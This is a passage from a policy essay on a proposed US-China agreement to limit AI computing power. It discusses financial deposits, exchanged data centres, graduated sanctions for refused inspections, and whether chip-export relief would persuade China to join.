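Both sides could also put down deposits. At $25,000 each, 2 million chips a year would cost $50 billion. The US government could place 10% of that, or $5 billion, in a bank in a neutral country, and Chinese buyers could claim it if Washington reimposed controls without a finding. China could make a similar deposit, which it would forfeit if it withdrew. The US government should fund the American deposit itself, because a president might not mind forfeiting Nvidia's money. Even so, $5 billion would not deter a president who thought American security was at stake, and Congress would have to approve the payment.

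Plan A's exchange of data centres puts far more at risk, but unequally. According to Davidson, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in the plan's 2040 scenario, and China has 20%. If both lost what they had built under the deal, the American advantage would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that a future American president would want to end the deal to gain that advantage. Kokotajlo replies that neither country would threaten to destroy so much computing power in a dispute over tariffs, because the loss would be too great.

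Graduated responses would reduce the danger for both sides. If China refused an inspection, the partners could first pause deliveries, then cut off rented computing power, and finally let chip licences run out. These measures are the easiest to reverse, so China could admit the inspectors and recover what it had lost. But a confirmed attempt to build superintelligence in secret would require the partners to withdraw everything at once, because waiting could give China time to finish.

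### Whether reversible relief would attract China

Relief that is small enough to withdraw may be too small to persuade China to join. If Huawei's output in 2026 matches Epoch AI's estimate, China will have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at home by the end of the year, even without the licensed imports. If it then joined on the terms of the base example, it would reach the 3.7 million limit in about four months.

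Beijing has held back its companies' purchases of Nvidia H200s, and in December 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited reports that Beijing would exclude approved American chips from its subsidy programmes. It may therefore be unwilling to give up control over its AI programme for permission to buy more of these chips. It might instead ask for advanced lithography machines, which its partners could not take back.

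One reply is that frontier chips would be a much better offer. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the gap to reach as much as 17 times by 2027. But a few hundred thousand frontier chips could also use up the stock limit, which counts computing power, not chips.

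A better reply is to offer much of the computing power in forms that China would lose if it left. If China rented 2 million H100-equivalents and held another 2 million licensed ones, the limit on its ordinary chips would rise to about 13 million, and a lower absolute ceiling would then matter more. The partners could therefore make a generous offer and still be able to threaten to withdraw it. But the locks on the licensed chips might not hold, and Beijing may refuse to depend on foreign providers for so much of its AI industry.

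China might also join for reasons other than chips. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and will not want a deal as long as they believe it. He expects them to change their minds only if they come to fear losing control of AI or decide that America's advantage in computing power will keep them from catching up. If they fear losing control, a modest offer might be enough. If they doubt they can catch up, selling China large numbers of chips before it joined would weaken its reason for joining, so the partners should save most of the relief for afterwards and deliver it in instalments.
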